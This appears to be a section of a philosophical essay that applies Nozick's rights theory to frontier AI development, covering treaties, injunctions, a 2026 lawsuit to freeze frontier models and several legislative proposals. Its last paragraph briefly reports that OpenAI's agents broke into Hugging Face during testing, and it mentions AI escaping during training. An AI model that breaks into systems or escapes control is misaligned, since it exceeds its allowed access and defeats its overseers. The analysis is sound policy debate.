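Nozick's rule that a protective association has only the rights its members transfer to it (page 89) also limits what a government may do abroad. American voters have no right to govern laboratories in China, so they can't transfer that right to their government. But their right not to be killed holds against a developer in Shenzhen as much as against one in San Francisco. If an American may stop the developer in self-defence, the government may do so on that person's behalf.

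This permission is narrower than a general power to regulate AI abroad. The American government could stop a foreign project that threatened everyone, because Americans would be among those at risk, but not one that endangered only people in China, unless they asked for help. It also could not ban safe foreign research to protect an American company's profits.

If the United States has the right to stop a dangerous AI project in Shenzhen, other countries have the same right, and Kenya may stop one in San Francisco. Nozick thinks the strongest protective agency has no special right to enforce its judgments, even though it may be the only one with the power to do so. A government that forced foreign laboratories to close while letting its own companies continue similar work would therefore be claiming a right that it denied to others.

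A treaty would help, because governments could accept the same limits and agree on how to check them. It would not fully solve the problem for a follower of Nozick, since signing a treaty doesn't give a government any rights its people lacked. But if the people already have a right to stop dangerous development, a treaty can be a fair and orderly way to use that right.

### Someone else will build it

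Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. If someone else will build a dangerous system anyway, a developer may feel that stopping would achieve nothing.

In a theory of rights, it is a poor excuse that someone else would do the harm anyway. If ten men are waiting to shoot you, the first is not permitted to fire just because the second would. Nozick rejects a "utilitarianism of rights", which would let people violate someone's rights whenever that reduced the total number of violations. His side constraints apply to each person's own actions, even when others will do worse.

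The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George can take a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will accept it. Someone who cares only about outcomes would tell George to take the job and work slowly. Williams thinks this ignores each person's special responsibility for their own actions.

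A careful developer has a better argument, which is that its work makes everyone safer. Suppose a reckless rival would impose a 10% risk of extinction if left alone. A careful company enters the race with a 5% risk of its own, but its example and its safety research cut the rival's risk to 3%. If the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 7.85%.

Everyone is safer than they would have been without the careful company, so the company could claim to have compensated them in advance, with safety instead of money.

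This is the strongest defence that a follower of Nozick could offer for a company like Anthropic, but it depends on the company reducing the total risk. If the rival's risk stayed at 10%, the total would rise to 14.5%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei says that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, but also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". The company's good intentions don't prove that it reduces the total, and the people it endangers have no reason to accept its own estimate.

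Even if the defence succeeds, it gives one company a reason not to stop alone. A ban that every developer obeyed would also remove the rival's risk, which would be better than 7.85%. The objection is therefore about whether governments can enforce such a ban.

### The dangers of enforcing a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares propose a treaty under which nobody could have more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways to build powerful AI. They say that if a country refused to close an illegal data centre, other countries should be ready to destroy the data centre, even if that country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They think the risk is worth taking because a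 superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

But the argument against AI developers seems to apply to the enforcers too, because they would also endanger people who hadn't agreed to the risk and whom nobody could compensate. Suppose enforcing the treaty carried a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. Each person would face a 0.5% risk of death, 50 times the highest threshold Hansson found.

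Nozick's discussion of self-defence offers no easy solution, because he leaves open whether people may fire at an attacking tank if the attackers have strapped innocent people to the front. Bystanders in a nuclear war would be in a similar position, except that many would be far from the target.

The enforcers could use the same defence as the careful developer. If they replaced a 5% risk of extinction with a 0.5% risk of death in a war, everyone would be safer. But anyone who put the risk from AI at 0.1% would think enforcement made them less safe, and they might be right. Justifying force therefore requires much more confidence in a high estimate of the risk than justifying an ordinary law, which doesn't risk a war.

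A ban could also concentrate power. An agency able to inspect every large computer in the world might use that ability against political opponents. If governments exempted their own secret projects, a ban on companies could lead to a small group using obedient AI to seize control, which is one of the outcomes the ban was supposed to prevent. A safer ban would apply to armies as well as companies and let rival countries inspect one another.

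These dangers count most heavily against a ban that relies on air strikes or leaves one government in charge. A country can close dangerous projects on its own territory with only inspectors and courts, though foreign developers might continue.

### Court orders

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. American courts often grant injunctions to prevent irreparable harm, or harm that money cannot remedy, so they are the closest legal equivalent to a ban on uncompensable harms. H2O's *A. L. K. Corp. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc*, part of an open legal casebook, gives the danger of losing a life or limb as a common example of irreparable harm.

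In *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, Sidak considers three economic meanings of "irreparable harm": harm that nobody can measure, harm that the person responsible can't pay for, and harm that destroys value instead of moving it from one person to another. Sidak thinks courts can usually measure the losses in business disputes, and that bankruptcy law and company takeovers can deal with firms that can't pay. But extinction would be irreparable in all three senses.

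But irreparable harm alone is not enough to get a court order before trial. Federal courts also consider whether the people suing are likely to win, whether the balance of hardships favours them, and whether an order would be in the public interest. In a 2008 case about whales and naval sonar, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not merely possible. A 5% chance of extinction is hardly "likely" in the ordinary sense. The people suing could answer that exposure to the risk is itself the harm, but a court would have to accept that, and Nozick left the question undecided.

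State courts in California are more flexible. They weigh the chance of winning at trial together with the harm that each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong case on one can make up for a weaker case on the other. The federal judge Richard Posner put a similar idea into a formula in 1986. A court should grant an order before trial if

*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>.

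Here *P* is the chance that the people suing will win, *H*<sub>p</sub> is the harm to them if the court wrongly refuses the order, and *H*<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Suppose AI development during a trial carries a 1% risk of killing eight billion people. At $1 million per life, the expected harm is $80 trillion. If stopping would cost the developers $3 trillion, the formula supports an order whenever the people suing have more than a 3.6% chance of winning. This is a cost–benefit calculation, so a follower of Nozick would reject the method but welcome the result. A judge would probably also hesitate to close an industry based on such a speculative figure.

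### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt frontier development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order that would bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day they sued. They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into stronger ones.

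The legal grounds are California's unfair competition law and public nuisance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, including the possible death of every human being. It also cites Anthropic's admission to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is close to the argument from uncompensable harm, but the nonprofits use it as evidence of how dangerous AI is, not as the reason the companies' conduct is illegal.

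The injury that lets the nonprofits sue is far more modest. California's unfair competition law requires private parties to have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Money could easily repair that loss, so the law lets them sue because of a compensable harm. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

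An order would also leave every developer outside the suit free to continue. It would resemble a ban with no end date, but California courts can modify or lift an injunction when the facts materially change. A company with convincing proof of safety could return to court to seek such a change, which would make the order more like a conditional prohibition.

Some states have asked for explicit conditions. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. This is closer to what the argument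 supports, though a judge would find it much harder to check whether a model is "aligned with human values" than whether it meets a limit on risk.

### Treaties, statements and bills

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its reasons include human obsolescence, the loss of freedom and control, and possible extinction. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Wozniak.

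The safety condition fits premise 4 well, since expert agreement that the risk was tiny would remove the reason for a ban. The public support condition comes from a different idea. If the risk is below the tolerable line, a developer doesn't need the public's permission under Nozick's theory, and if it is far above the line, a majority can't consent for the minority. Someone who thinks important decisions should be democratic has a good reason to want both conditions, but that reason doesn't depend on compensation.

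Amodei's November plan is less restrictive. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators on site. The government could block risky training, and companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible.

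Amodei also denies that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of dice, because he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, that is a reason for a conditional prohibition, which would require those choices before development continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The 90-day waiting period would achieve little by itself. If a 5% risk falls by 10% a year, it would still be about 4.9% after 90 days, so the plan depends mostly on what evaluators find during the wait and whether the government acts on it.

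Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let government officials block a model's release if it imminently risked more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Anthropic could pay $1 billion, so the threshold has little to do with whether anyone can compensate for the harm. A catastrophe likely only in ten years might also not count as imminent.

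David Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry leader wants rules that will protect it from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf, who favours regulation, raises a related worry about letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. An interested party can still be right about a danger, but the criticism is a good reason to reject any rule that stops newcomers while letting the leading companies continue, since the leaders' systems are probably the most dangerous.

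*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

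| Proposal | Closest policy | What triggers or lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Conditional prohibition | Lifts with scientific agreement on safety and public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Long prohibition | Lifts only once people know how to build superintelligence safely |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Power to block | Applies when a model poses an imminent risk above a set size |
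| FRONTIER Act | Power to block | Applies when the government judges a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Licence | Lifts when the government approves a release |
| SAFE AI Act | Power to block, with possible speed limits | Applies when the government judges a model dangerous or growth too fast |

None of these proposals depends on the claim that some harms are uncompensable. Their supporters can defend them simply as ways to prevent disasters. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers pay for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders, which assumes that developers can pay for it. Someone who accepts the argument from uncompensable harm could still support several of the proposals for a different reason.

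The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three federal proposals to a conditional prohibition, because it would bar a developer from releasing a model whose safety was still in doubt. But approval before release comes too late for a system that can escape during training or testing, and OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face.
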